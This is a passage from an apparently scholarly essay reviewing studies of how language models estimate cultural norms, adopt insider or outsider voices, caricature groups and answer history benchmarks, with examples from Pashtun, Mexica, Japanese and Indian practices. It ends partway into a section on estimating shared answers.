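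All four models underestimated how much the societies differ. The spread of their estimates across societies was between 43 and 49 percent of the real spread. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. With correlations that weak, a model would pick the stricter of two random societies about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

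Some similarity between the estimates for different countries is sensible, because a forecaster who knows little about a country should guess close to the world average. GPT-5's correlation was 0.27. At that level, the guesses with the smallest errors would have about 27 percent of the real spread. GPT-5's guesses had 49 percent, so they made countries look too alike but still varied more than its knowledge justified.

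The models did best on kissing and flirting. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more openly about cultural differences in such behavior. Practices like widow burning are also much written about, so a model may know more about them than about norms involving newspapers. Unfortunately, much of that writing repeats the popular account.

Prompting in local languages helped modestly. It closed 22 to 69 percent of the gap between the spread in the models' answers and the real spread. But in a closer check on four societies, the extra differences matched the real ones for only two of the four models. No model reproduced the difference between Algerians and Saudis, who had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, in either language.

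When a prompt names no society, models seem to default to their own picture of the United States. The models' answers were closest to that picture in three cases out of four and second closest in the fourth, but they were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers.

About 70 percent of the people surveyed were students, but GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it about students specifically. The estimates were worse for poorer countries, as in Zewail's study, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how sharply its people distinguished between situations. Whether the models of late 2026 would do better is unknown. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 to review their drafts but did not test either model.

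Other recent results are more encouraging. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about religion, politics, family and work. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares 43 countries and finds that when a model's internal representations of two countries are similar, people in those countries also tend to answer the survey similarly, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.54. The correlation for geographic distance is only 0.25. Models therefore capture, at least roughly, which countries resemble each other.

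The wording of the prompt also affects how accurately a model describes people's values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the same survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They told the model that the user came from a given country, told it to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. Asking for a prediction brought every model except Claude closest to the real answers. GPT-5.4's average error, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.34 with no country mentioned, 0.31 when it answered as if it came from the country and 0.27 when it predicted the answer.

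The models adjusted well on religion but badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. The improvements were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. The researchers measured how far naming a country moved the answers in the right direction, and the models' unprompted answers were further off for Jordan than for Britain. The larger improvement therefore doesn't mean that the models describe Jordan more accurately than Britain.

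### When a model's own ethics gets in the way

A model may guess a culture's values badly because its training data includes too little about that culture. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, propose that a model's representation of right and wrong also interferes when it infers what another culture accepts. In one of their examples, a model was asked how people in Poland greet each other. It chose warm smiles and steady eye contact, which many Americans would consider nicer, over the recorded norm of a polite nod without prolonged eye contact.

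They tested the idea in three steps on 12 open models: LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B, each with and without extra training to follow instructions.

1. As a model processes a sentence, it turns the sentence into long lists of numbers. The researchers fed in 6,658 short descriptions of acts that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain had judged right or wrong. They then looked for the direction in this space of numbers that best separated the right acts from the wrong ones. In the best case, it correctly sorted 82 percent of acts that hadn't been used to find it.
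2. They asked the models whether the behaviour in 1,818 everyday scenes from 75 countries was acceptable, and measured how far each scene lay towards the "right" end of that direction. In one scene, a guest gives her friend flowers with both hands, which is good manners in Lebanon.
3. They compared these positions with the models' mistakes. In the instruction-trained LLaMA-2 13B, the further an acceptable custom lay from "right", the more the model tended to reject it (a correlation of −0.55). Unacceptable behaviour that lay close to "right" tended to win approval (0.59).

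The pattern was generally stronger in models with the extra training, and mostly absent in Gemma-2. Customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia were closest to "right", and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were furthest from it.

However, the scenes didn't name the country. A model had to infer it from hints such as a friend called Nadia, and anyone who can't tell where a scene takes place will fall back on their own manners. The second set of questions, which includes the one about Poland, does name the culture. On those questions, in five of the six instruction-trained models, the wrong answers a model chose lay closer to "right" than the correct answers it missed. The effect was usually small, but it is better evidence of interference than the scenes provide.

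Correlation alone can't show that the ethical direction causes the mistakes, so Ramezani and Xu also pushed LLaMA-2 13B's internal numbers towards "right" while it was judging a scene. Its overall score improved because it rejected fewer acceptable customs, but it also approved of more unacceptable ones. This shows that the ethical direction can affect a model's judgement of table manners and gifts, although pushing the model along it made the model more lenient rather than better informed about places such as Lebanon.

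These are small models, and most of the customs carry little moral weight. Ramezani and Xu suggest that later research look at practices such as polygamy and child marriage, where interference might be stronger. If it is, a model asked what Pashtuns think of giving a girl in marriage to end a feud could report its own disapproval as theirs. Many Pashtuns do condemn the practice, so the answer might be true, but it would be based on the model's disapproval rather than on what Pashtuns think, and it could leave out those who defend the practice.

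### The moral of the story

Rating scales leave people no room to give reasons. For *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) instead collected written morals of stories, which are closer to explanations. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country with its own main language, into all 14 languages. Three readers for each story in each language wrote down its moral, giving 588 in all. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models did the same task and were told to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

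The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were closer in meaning to a typical reader's moral than two readers' morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less from language to language than the readers' did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The models also favoured common themes, such as security and kindness, over rarer ones, such as power and pleasure.

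The models had little cultural difference to erase, because readers who shared a language agreed only slightly more than readers who didn't, and the gap was so small that it could be chance. The models mainly lost the variety among readers everywhere. For explaining a moral practice, this may be more serious than losing differences between cultures, because insiders disagree and a model that always gives the most typical reading will leave the dissenters out.

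Other readers, when made to choose, consistently preferred the morals GPT-4o wrote to those written by people, even by people from their own country. Asking readers which cultural explanation they like may therefore be a poor way to check its accuracy.

*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, compared what people in nine countries consider most important in their culture with what Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku mention when they describe it. GPT-4o and Claude matched local priorities less well for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend. The three models made very similar errors, with correlations of about 0.97, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared bias.

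The scoring could explain much of that agreement. The researchers sorted everything into 11 topics and counted a topic once if a model's answer mentioned it at all. The models' long answers mentioned nearly every topic, so their profiles were nearly even. People's short answers produced a very uneven profile, with about 45 percent of their labels under architecture and physical spaces. Comparing three nearly even profiles with the same uneven one produces almost the same errors each time.

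Only about 7 percent of people's labels concerned values, norms, beliefs or morality. The labels don't record why something mattered to people, so this share doesn't show that they care more about buildings than about right and wrong. For example, one German answered "Berlin wall", which counted as architecture.

### Does the result depend on the form of the question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that many findings about models' cultural values come from how researchers ask the questions. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

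Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, which came from making the model choose between lives in two countries. When they forced a choice, they also found unequal preferences, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements.

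The objection most weakens claims about what a model itself values, since those claims can't be checked against a right answer and may reflect only the questionnaire. It is also a good reason to distrust role play. Khan and colleagues told models to answer like people from 15 countries. Even with carefully optimised prompts, the models' answers differed from the human ones about twice as much as different countries' answers differed from each other.

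A prediction about a named population is easier to defend, because a survey can prove it wrong. Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid", and they recommend that researchers register their hypotheses in advance. Eriksson and colleagues did this before testing the last three of their models. They also reworded the question and replaced the six-point scale with one from 0 to 100. Every model still understated the differences between societies under every version, so this finding withstands the objection best.

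The low guesses for non-Western countries persisted across languages, questionnaires and model families, but the doubt about how people use rating scales remains. Interference from a model's own ethics appeared with two sets of questions, though not in every model. I would give the least weight to any single figure for a single country.

### What a national average leaves out

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a model can explain a moral practice. The tests compare numbers or topics and don't measure the tone or stance of what a model writes, which other experiments examine. The tests also cover only living people, and the values of the average Japanese adult in 2026 are poor evidence of what a student pilot valued in 1945.

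The survey categories are also too broad. Historians want to know whether the pilots were loyal to the emperor, to their country or to the friends flying beside them, but all three would raise the same loyalty score in a survey of Japan. Even an exact prediction of that score would not answer the historians' question. A model with access to Hayashi's letters could answer it well, even if it predicted the score badly.

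A national average also can't explain disagreements within a society. The widow Dekabbe burned herself against her parents' wishes, but any survey would have given all three the same national score.

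## Insider voice, outsider voice and generalisation in model writing

A model that explains a practice also has to choose between an insider's and an outsider's voice. "We settle our quarrels in a jirga" and "they settle their quarrels in a jirga" state the same fact, but only the first presents the speaker as a member of the group. Researchers have begun to measure this choice in longer texts, along with how often models generalise about a group and how much they exaggerate its peculiarities.

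### Reporters who sound at home in America

In *InsideOut* (2026), first released in 2025 as *CultureLens*, Wan, Chen and Chang asked models to play a reporter. A typical prompt asks for the full script of an interview about Zambian cultures, in Zambia, with Mulenga, a 40-year-old male writer. The researchers used four wordings and ten countries, and varied the interviewee's age, sex, name and occupation, for a total of 4,000 prompts. The prompts didn't specify where the reporter came from, so the reporter's stance was the model's default.

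Five models wrote the scripts: GPT-4o and small open models from Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, then judged whether the interviewer in each script used language suggesting that they were not part of the interviewee's culture.

The researchers calculated three scores from the answers. The externality percentage is the share of a country's scripts in which the reporter sounds like an outsider. The perspective deviation is the standard deviation of that share across the ten countries. The alignment gap is the average share for the nine other countries minus the American share. The table gives the externality percentages.

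| Country | Average of the five models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 5–21% |
| India | 36% | 19–51% |
| China | 47% | 42–52% |
| Pakistan | 48% | 42–59% |
| Russia | 53% | 42–62% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59% | 49–67% |
| Mexico | 61% | 57–64% |
| Cuba | 61% | 52–70% |
| Zambia | 61% | 53–68% |
| Papua New Guinea | 83% | 73–94% |

The models' reporters sounded like insiders in more than 88 percent of the American scripts. In six of the other nine countries, most reporters sounded like visitors, while in India, China and Pakistan most sounded like insiders. Qwen's reporter sounded foreign less often in India (19 percent) than DeepSeek's did in the United States (21 percent).

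The scripts also differed in subject. The words that most distinguished the American scripts included "inclusion", "individualism" and "systemic". For China they included "piety", "dragon" and "lantern", and for Papua New Guinea "feathers", "headdresses" and "tribes". In examples from Wan and colleagues, the reporter invites an American to reflect on personal choices but asks people in China and Pakistan about tradition and how it conflicts with modern life. This seems worse than the difference in tone, because a Zambian reader could probably forgive a reporter for being foreign more easily than for asking only about initiation rites.

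The stance score is rough. Two students who each labelled 100 scripts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the students and o4-mini was 0.53. A script also counts as an insider's if it merely lacks signs of distance, so a script of bland questions would count. Even a reporter born in Zambia might well ask a dancer to explain a ceremony, because readers elsewhere need the explanation.

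### How the remedies closed the gap

Wan and colleagues first checked whether the bias arose because the models knew too little about the other countries. They gave GPT-4o relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit, and the bias didn't shrink. This preliminary test suggests that a model's tone doesn't depend much on the facts it is given.

They then tried two kinds of remedy. The first adds ten guidelines for fair interviewing to the prompt, such as avoiding assumptions and asking everyone equally deep questions. The second makes the model revise its draft. In one version, the model criticises and rewrites its own script. In another, one copy of the model criticises the script and a second rewrites it. The most elaborate version repeats a cycle of criticism, planning and rewriting up to three times.

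By the researchers' own scores, separating the critic from the rewriter cut the alignment gap by 63 percent on average across the five models. The repeated cycle, which they report only for GPT-4o, cut it by 78 percent.

However, the gap narrowed because GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider more often in both groups of scripts, with the larger increase in the American ones. In this smaller test of 500 prompts, the reporter at first sounded like an outsider in almost none of the American scripts and in 61 percent of the scripts about other countries, such as Cuba and Zambia. After the repeated cycle, the figures were 80 percent and 93 percent.

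This is because the guidelines ask for objectivity without over-familiarity, and the repeated cycle treats "insider positioning" as a fault to remove. Wan and colleagues think fairness requires a consistent stance, whether insider or outsider, and a model that treats everyone as foreign meets that requirement. Their idea of fairness is defensible, but a developer could reach a perfect score without improving any explanations.

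### Reddit questions and automatic judges

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) studied language models' answers to real questions in *Not What, But How*. Their method, FRANZ, takes its idea of stance from the anthropological debate about emic (insider) and etic (outsider) accounts. They collected 376,350 posts from 57 Reddit forums and assigned each forum to India, China, the Philippines, the United States, Korea, Russia or Turkey. Three fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, answered every post without being told to sound local.

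Llama models then labelled each of the 1.1 million answers by its stance, whether it generalised about a cultural group, and whether it showed any of nine humanlike cues, such as empathy or a claim to a personal history. They also checked each answer against the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of conversation, which are roughly that a speaker should be truthful, relevant and clear, and say neither too much nor too little.

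The forums represent countries only loosely. More than half of the posts come from Indian forums, and the list of those forums includes IndianCountry, a forum for Native Americans. The American list includes a forum on the Copa América, South America's football championship. Over a third of the Chinese posts are about language, and many of those presumably come from foreigners learning Chinese.

All three models mostly answered as outsiders, without generalising and without humanlike cues. Ministral took an insider's stance most often. It also generalised most, followed by Gemma and then Llama, in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic. No model generalised in more than about 15 percent of its answers. Gemma followed Grice's maxims of conversation best, but all three models tended to say too much.

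In Pawar and colleagues' labels, an answer's stance had almost no bearing on whether it generalised. This gives little support to their suspicion that a model without an insider's perspective might fall back on generalisations. An answer can say "we" throughout and still make sweeping claims about what "we Indians" are like.

Answers that sounded like an insider's were more likely to express emotion, show empathy or validate the user's feelings. Pawar and colleagues warn that people may therefore mistake a warm answer for a culturally informed one. They also admit that the judges may have created part of the link. For example, "I understand how frustrating that is" expresses sympathy in the first person, so the judges could label an answer containing it as both empathetic and insider.

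Two people checked the judges' labels on 150 answers for each of the four characteristics:

| Label | First checker agreed | Second checker agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 75% | 100% |
| Outsider | 99% | 96% |
| Generalising | 71% | 71% |
| Not generalising | 100% | 98% |
| Truthful in style | 94% | 92% |
| Right amount of information | 71% | 82% |
| Relevant | 51% | 73% |
| Clear | 71% | 84% |

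More than a quarter of the flagged generalisations were false alarms, and the relevance labels are too noisy to support many conclusions. Every checked answer came from Llama, which seldom generalised or sounded like an insider, so the figures for those two labels probably come from only a few answers. Llama also judged its own answers. When the team tried Gemma as a judge on a test set, its agreement with Llama was 0.73.

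### Spotting a generalisation by its grammar

The judge for generalisations looks at how a sentence is built and ignores whether it is true. Following the communication researcher Camiel Beukeboom, Pawar and colleagues look for the name of a group, a lasting trait or habit, and a grammatical form that extends the trait to the whole group. The rule would flag all of these:

- "Pashtuns are proud" (a plain plural)
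- "A Pashtun never forgets an insult" (a singular with "a")
- "The Pashtun lives by honour" (a singular with "the")
- "Pashtuns always take revenge" (an adverb such as "always")

"Many Pashtuns prefer the jirga to the courts" would pass, because "many" limits the claim. "My Pashtun neighbour is proud" would also pass, because it is about one person.

The rule identifies a real fault, but it doesn't separate true claims from false ones. It excludes "Hindus cremate their dead", which is true of most Hindus, but allows "Many Hindu widows burned on their husbands' pyres", which would mislead most readers about how rare this was.

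A plain plural can still mislead. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though about 99 percent of mosquitoes don't. She argues that people generalise from very few cases when a trait is striking and dangerous. Widow burning and human sacrifice are both, so readers are likely to take a plain plural about them as describing nearly everyone.

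### Putting a number on caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) tried to measure caricature in *CoMPosT*. They built on a 1975 definition in which a caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. Their measure has two components: individuation (whether one can tell the portrayed group from people in general) and exaggeration.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 comments on computers as a nonbinary person. For comparison, GPT-4 also writes comments on computers by "a person", with no group named, and comments by a nonbinary person with no topic named. Each set contains 100 texts, which software converts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers then calculate the two scores:

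1. **Individuation.** A classifier learns from 80 percent of the nonbinary person's and the unnamed person's comments on computers, then tries to tell the rest apart. Its accuracy is the score. At 50 percent it is only guessing, and the comments can't be a caricature.
2. **Exaggeration.** The researchers find the words that best separate the comments with no topic from the comments with no group. These words define the two ends of a line, one for the group and one for the topic. The score is how far the nonbinary person's comments on computers lie towards the group's end.

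If *s* is a set's average similarity to the group's end of the line, the exaggeration score is

The ratio is (*s* of the scored comments − *s* of the comments with no group) ÷ (*s* of the comments with no topic − *s* of the comments with no group).

With invented values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, this gives 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the comments read like anybody's remarks on computers. A score of 1 means the nonbinary person talks about being nonbinary whatever the topic. GPT-4's comments came close to that because they were mostly about identity.

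In a simulated online forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative characters had the highest exaggeration scores. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than narrow ones. A narrow question such as "How does a family decide whether to accept a girl as compensation?" might also get a better answer than a broad one such as "What do Pashtuns think about justice?", though the experiment didn't cover questions like these.

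The score misses some obvious stereotypes, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-4 simulated a woman without being given a topic, she praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet the female character's scores were low. The calculation uses no data from real people, so it measures distance from GPT-4's own idea of an ordinary person. It would also work badly for questions about a group's own customs. If someone asks a simulated Pashtun about jirgas, talk of honour is typical of both the group and the topic, so the two ends of the line are nearly the same.

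A caricature also leaves things out, which this score doesn't measure directly. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) looked for omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, and simplification, where a model shows only one side of it.

To test for simplification, Qadri and colleagues had a model describe 50 cities, 50 times each, and paid people to mark the themes. European and North American cities scored highest for culture, which covers things like museums, architecture and language. Nine of the ten cities that scored lowest for culture were in Africa or Asia, as were seven of the ten that scored highest for the economy. The researchers see this as a "single story" about Africa, a phrase they take from the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie. But in their own figures, 21 percent of the African descriptions mentioned culture and 20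 percent mentioned the economy. The model wrote less about culture for African cities than for European ones, but it didn't reduce African cities to their economies.

To test for omission, they asked which city someone who likes art, museums or spirituality should visit. None of the 280 answers named a city in West, Central or East Africa, while 49 percent named one in southern Europe. Cities in southern Asia came up often only in answers about spirituality, and about two-thirds of the region's mentions were of Varanasi, a Hindu pilgrimage city on the Ganges. Varanasi is a sensible suggestion for that interest. The distortion appears only across many answers, so someone who reads only one can't notice it.

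### An insider's tone without an insider's account

A model might try to avoid condescension by speaking as a member of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well models do this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and asked questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Some people answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, also answered as members. The researchers measured whether the models' answers were closer to the real members' answers or to the imitations.

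For several groups they were closer to the imitations. When the question was what belonging to the group is like, they were clearly closer in 18 of 24 comparisons (six similarity measures for each of four models) for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for white people. On political questions the pattern persisted for the first two groups but was much weaker for white people. It disappeared on narrow tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

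When GPT-4 wrote an opinion on immigration in the voice of a person with impaired vision, the text focused on being unable to see "the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person trying to imagine blindness might write this, but a blind person would probably just talk about immigration.

Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn from web text, where the author's identity is seldom stated and outsiders name a group at least as readily as its members do. When a model learns from the phrase "a blind person", it is therefore often learning what sighted people write. Replacing "a Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real group members, but differences remained.

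These models are old and the groups are American, but work on somewhat newer models has found similar results. Researchers at Penn State had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 play more than 1,500 characters who described themselves. Compared with real people of similar backgrounds, the characters used more stereotyped language and overemphasized race.

An insider's tone is therefore not an emic account. An emic account has to use the insiders' own distinctions, while tone is a matter of pronouns, warmth and assumed familiarity. Pawar and colleagues deliberately had their judge assess stance and not factual correctness. Their judge would presumably give the first of these sentences the insider label and the second the outsider label:

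- "We gave our lives gladly, as our samurai ancestors had taught us."
- "Hayashi Ichizō told his mother he was happy to go, but wrote elsewhere that he could not honestly say he wished to die for the emperor."

The first is the popular account of the kamikaze pilots with the pronoun changed. The second identifies whose words it reports. Geertz's description of the Javanese widower is also entirely in an outsider's voice, but it is still an emic account.

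The first sentence also misleads the reader about who is speaking. Readers give "we" some of the trust they would give a witness, but a model has never belonged to any of the groups it can speak for. "We" also hides disagreement. "We Pashtuns accept baad" leaves out Samar Minallah, a Pashtun who campaigned against it. The problem is worst where no testimony exists. A model that writes as an Indian widow on the pyre invents the evidence that officials, priests and reformers lacked.

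A model that writes in an insider's voice may also show an insider's partiality. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". The models showed a bias like the human tendency to favour one's own group and disparage others. A model that speaks as the Mexica might therefore defend them when the user only wanted to understand them.

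Relying on a real insider's words may not be enough to avoid caricature. In the survey that MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues used, one French person named the baguette, the beret and snails as the most important parts of their culture. The answer may have been a joke, but an account of France that relied on it would be a caricature either way.

A model can still use the first person when it quotes a named insider, who can truthfully say "we". If asked, it can also write a monologue in the voice of a pilot or a widow, provided it makes clear that the speech is invented.

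### Does an outsider's tone make people strange?

A good reply to this argument is that an outsider's tone isn't neutral if a model uses it only for some people. If a model writes scripts in which a reporter chats with an American about her choices but asks a Pakistani man to explain his traditions, the scripts imply that Americans are normal and Pakistanis need explaining. A Pakistani reader may also conclude that the scripts weren't written for people like him.

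The American anthropologist Horace Miner demonstrated the effect in a 1956 paper on the body rituals of the Nacirema, whose name is "American" spelled backwards. He described toothbrushing as a daily "mouth-rite" in which people put a small bundle of hog hairs and some magical powders into their mouths and move the bundle about in a series of formal gestures.

The reply is right about the harm, but changing the pronoun wouldn't repair it. "We perform the mouth-rite with hog hairs and magical powders" is as strange as Miner's version, because "rite" and "magical" are Miner's categories and not the Nacirema's. "They brush their teeth with toothpaste to keep them healthy" is still in an outsider's voice, but it sounds ordinary because its description of the act is emic, meaning that it uses the Nacirema's own categories.

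A model can therefore keep the third person, as long as it does so for everyone. It can avoid a distant "they" by naming the people it means, such as "landowners in Swat" or "Hayashi's squadron". It should also cover the same things about every society, including what people choose and what they argue about. A writer can test a sentence by writing the same one about a society they know well. "Americans accept gun deaths because their culture values freedom" would strike most Americans as crude, because they have argued about guns for decades. "Pashtuns accept baad because their culture values honour" is crude for the same reason.

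## Checking an explanation against specialist scholarship

A fluent answer about Pashtun councils or Mexica sacrifice can be wrong in ways most readers won't notice, so somebody who knows the subject has to check it. Researchers have built several tests of how well models answer history questions, but most of these tests check short facts. An AI explaining a moral practice also has to give people's reasons, report disagreements and admit what nobody knows.

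### Present, absent or inferred

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) turns part of the Seshat Global History Databank into multiple-choice questions. Seshat is a research project that has recorded facts about past societies in a standard form since 2011. The part used in the benchmark has 36,000 entries on about 600 societies. A typical entry records whether a society had something, such as writing, at a given time. The coder marks it "present" or "absent" if there is direct evidence, and "inferred present" or "inferred absent" if the evidence is only indirect.

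Seven models took the test in August 2024. GPT-4-Turbo did best with 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. These are balanced scores, which average a model's accuracy on each of the four answers. Without balancing, a model could score 47 percent by always answering "present." *HiST-LLM*, Stanford AIMS Lab's record of the results, still lists only those seven models. It gives unbalanced scores, the highest of which is 53 percent.

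All seven models are long out of date. GPT-4-Turbo's lowest score was 39 percent, on the years after 1500, which include the fall of Tenochtitlan and the widow burnings in Bengal. Hauser and colleagues concluded that the models fell short of experts, but no experts took the test, and a historian of medieval Japan might well do badly on questions about ancient Peru.

Suppose a question in this format asks whether human sacrifice was present in Tenochtitlan in 1500. The skulls found under Guatemala Street leave little doubt that the right answer is "present". The question would detect the error of denying that the Mexica sacrificed people, but a model could answer it correctly and still produce the false claims that they killed 80,400 captives in four days or that they sacrificed people for protein.

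A code such as "present" doesn't record how common a practice was. It is correct for widow burning in Bengal in 1824, when about 0.2 percent of new Hindu widows burned, and it would be just as correct if half of them had. The code also leaves out the reasons people gave and the names of those who objected.

The "inferred" answers are the most useful part of the design, because a model can choose them correctly only with knowledge of what kind of evidence historians have. But the test has no "unknown" option, so all four answers would be wrong for a question about whether the widow Khooshaulee wanted to die.

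### Missing evidence counted as absence

A dispute over the Seshat databank shows how much an unknown can matter. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, a team led by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse used the databank to study moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging each other, and concluded that belief in them appeared only after societies had grown to around a million people. If so, the belief can't have caused that growth, contrary to a well-known theory.

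Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 61 percent of the entries on moralizing gods were blank. Most of the blanks were for smaller societies, and Whitehouse's team had counted them as "absent". If a people had always believed in a punishing god but began to write only once they numbered a million, this method would make the belief seem to begin with the writing. When Beheim and colleagues left the blanks out, or filled them in by standard statistical methods, the result reversed and the gods came first.

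Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. According to Retraction Watch, their own reanalysis had weakened the conclusions. But they published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and one of them wrote in a note added to *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the new analyses confirmed the original finding. In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) repeated that they had tested the claim that moralizing gods played a decisive part in the rise of complex societies and "found it wanting". The retraction shows that the first analysis was unsound, but it doesn't settle whether complex societies or moralizing gods came first.

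Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020), in *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, had broader "serious concerns" about how Seshat turns historical evidence into codes. They are rivals of a sort, since they work on a different database of religious history, but it is fair to question the quality of the coding. Research assistants enter most of the data under the supervision of established scholars, and outside experts had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 entries in HiST-LLM. Hauser and colleagues expect a review of the rest to change fewer than 5 percent. They also say most of the sources are in English. A model that learned from English books could therefore repeat a mistake in an answer key based on the same books, such as the idea that samurai constantly used the word "bushido".

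Writers make the Seshat team's mistake in prose too, for example when they conclude that sacrifice was rare because the Nahua annals hardly mention it.

### Historians with and without their books

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers. Its benchmark, ProHist-Bench, has 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. One question is how the Ming dynasty punished candidates who cheated. Historians wrote the questions and listed the points a good answer should contain, about 27 per question and 10,891 in all. A judge model checks each answer against these points, adds up the marks, subtracts penalties (five marks for inventing a source) and converts the total to a score out of 100.

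About 20 history professors and doctoral students also answered questions from the test. They averaged 29 from memory and 61 when they could consult books. The best of the 18 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 34. The fairer comparison is with the historians' score from memory, since the models had no books either. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which helped less on average than telling them to answer as a historian. The researchers did not give them the 125 specialist works that the historians had used to write the answers.

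Even with books, the historians lost 39 marks out of 100. A list of 27 points partly measures how closely an answer resembles the one a colleague wrote, so a good answer that makes different points will lose marks. The low score probably doesn't mean the historians didn't know their subject.

The models were weakest at presenting different scholars' views and relating them to each other. Most earned between 2 and 12 percent of the points for this skill, and the best earned 23 percent. Explaining bushido or Roop Kanwar's death depends on this skill, but it accounts for only 97 of the test's 10,891 points. The historians also excluded questions that were too contested for a stable answer key, so the test leaves out the hardest kind of question.

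One task was to write an examination essay as a Qing dynasty candidate would have, avoiding the characters in emperors' names (the penalty for a mistake was 60 marks). Qwen3-Max scored 87 on this task and 18 on the questions about the examinations. The marking schemes differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap again suggests that a model can write like an insider much better than it can explain what the insiders were doing.

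Tools help models as books helped the historians. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduces HistBench, a set of 414 questions involving 29 languages. Some of the questions require reading manuscripts or images. GPT-4o answered 19 percent correctly. A system built on GPT-4o, with added tools for translation, text recognition and archive searches, answered 29 percent correctly on the first try.

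*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that models did much worse when they had to write answers instead of choosing them. They also did worse on world history than on Western history. A high score on a multiple-choice history test is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain a Mexica festival.

Models have improved greatly since these tests, and the best ones of late 2026 would probably score much higher on ProHist-Bench. The newer results are for other kinds of work. On a benchmark run by RISE, a research support group at the University of Basel, several recent models score nearly 99 out of 100 at repairing damaged data files of old newspaper advertisements. Historians need this work, but it doesn't require working out what anyone believed.

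### Who writes the answer key?

Tests about living cultures have more trouble with the answer key, because the people who know the answers disagree. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 benchmarks of culture and bias and found six recurring faults. Their table actually has 21 rows, and its ticks add up as follows:

- 20 have a skewed pool of sources or contributors, such as Reddit or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, urban and male.
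- 16 let a few people who label the data speak for a whole group.
- 7 reduce moral judgements to rating scales or yes-or-no answers.
- 6 treat countries as cultures.
- 6 treat the majority's answer as the correct one.
- 4 strip the questions of their context.

The counts are rough. One of the 21, CoCo-LM, is a method for training models, not a benchmark of culture. The criticism of majority voting still matters. If 12 of 20 Pashtuns approved of a settlement, a benchmark that uses majority voting would record that Pashtuns approve of it and would mark a model wrong for reporting the disagreement.

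AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep such disagreements and record people's reasons, and that insiders and social scientists help write the questions. They don't explain how to score an answer when the reference answers conflict. An older method from anthropology can at least detect such conflicts.

### Estimating whether a shared answer exists

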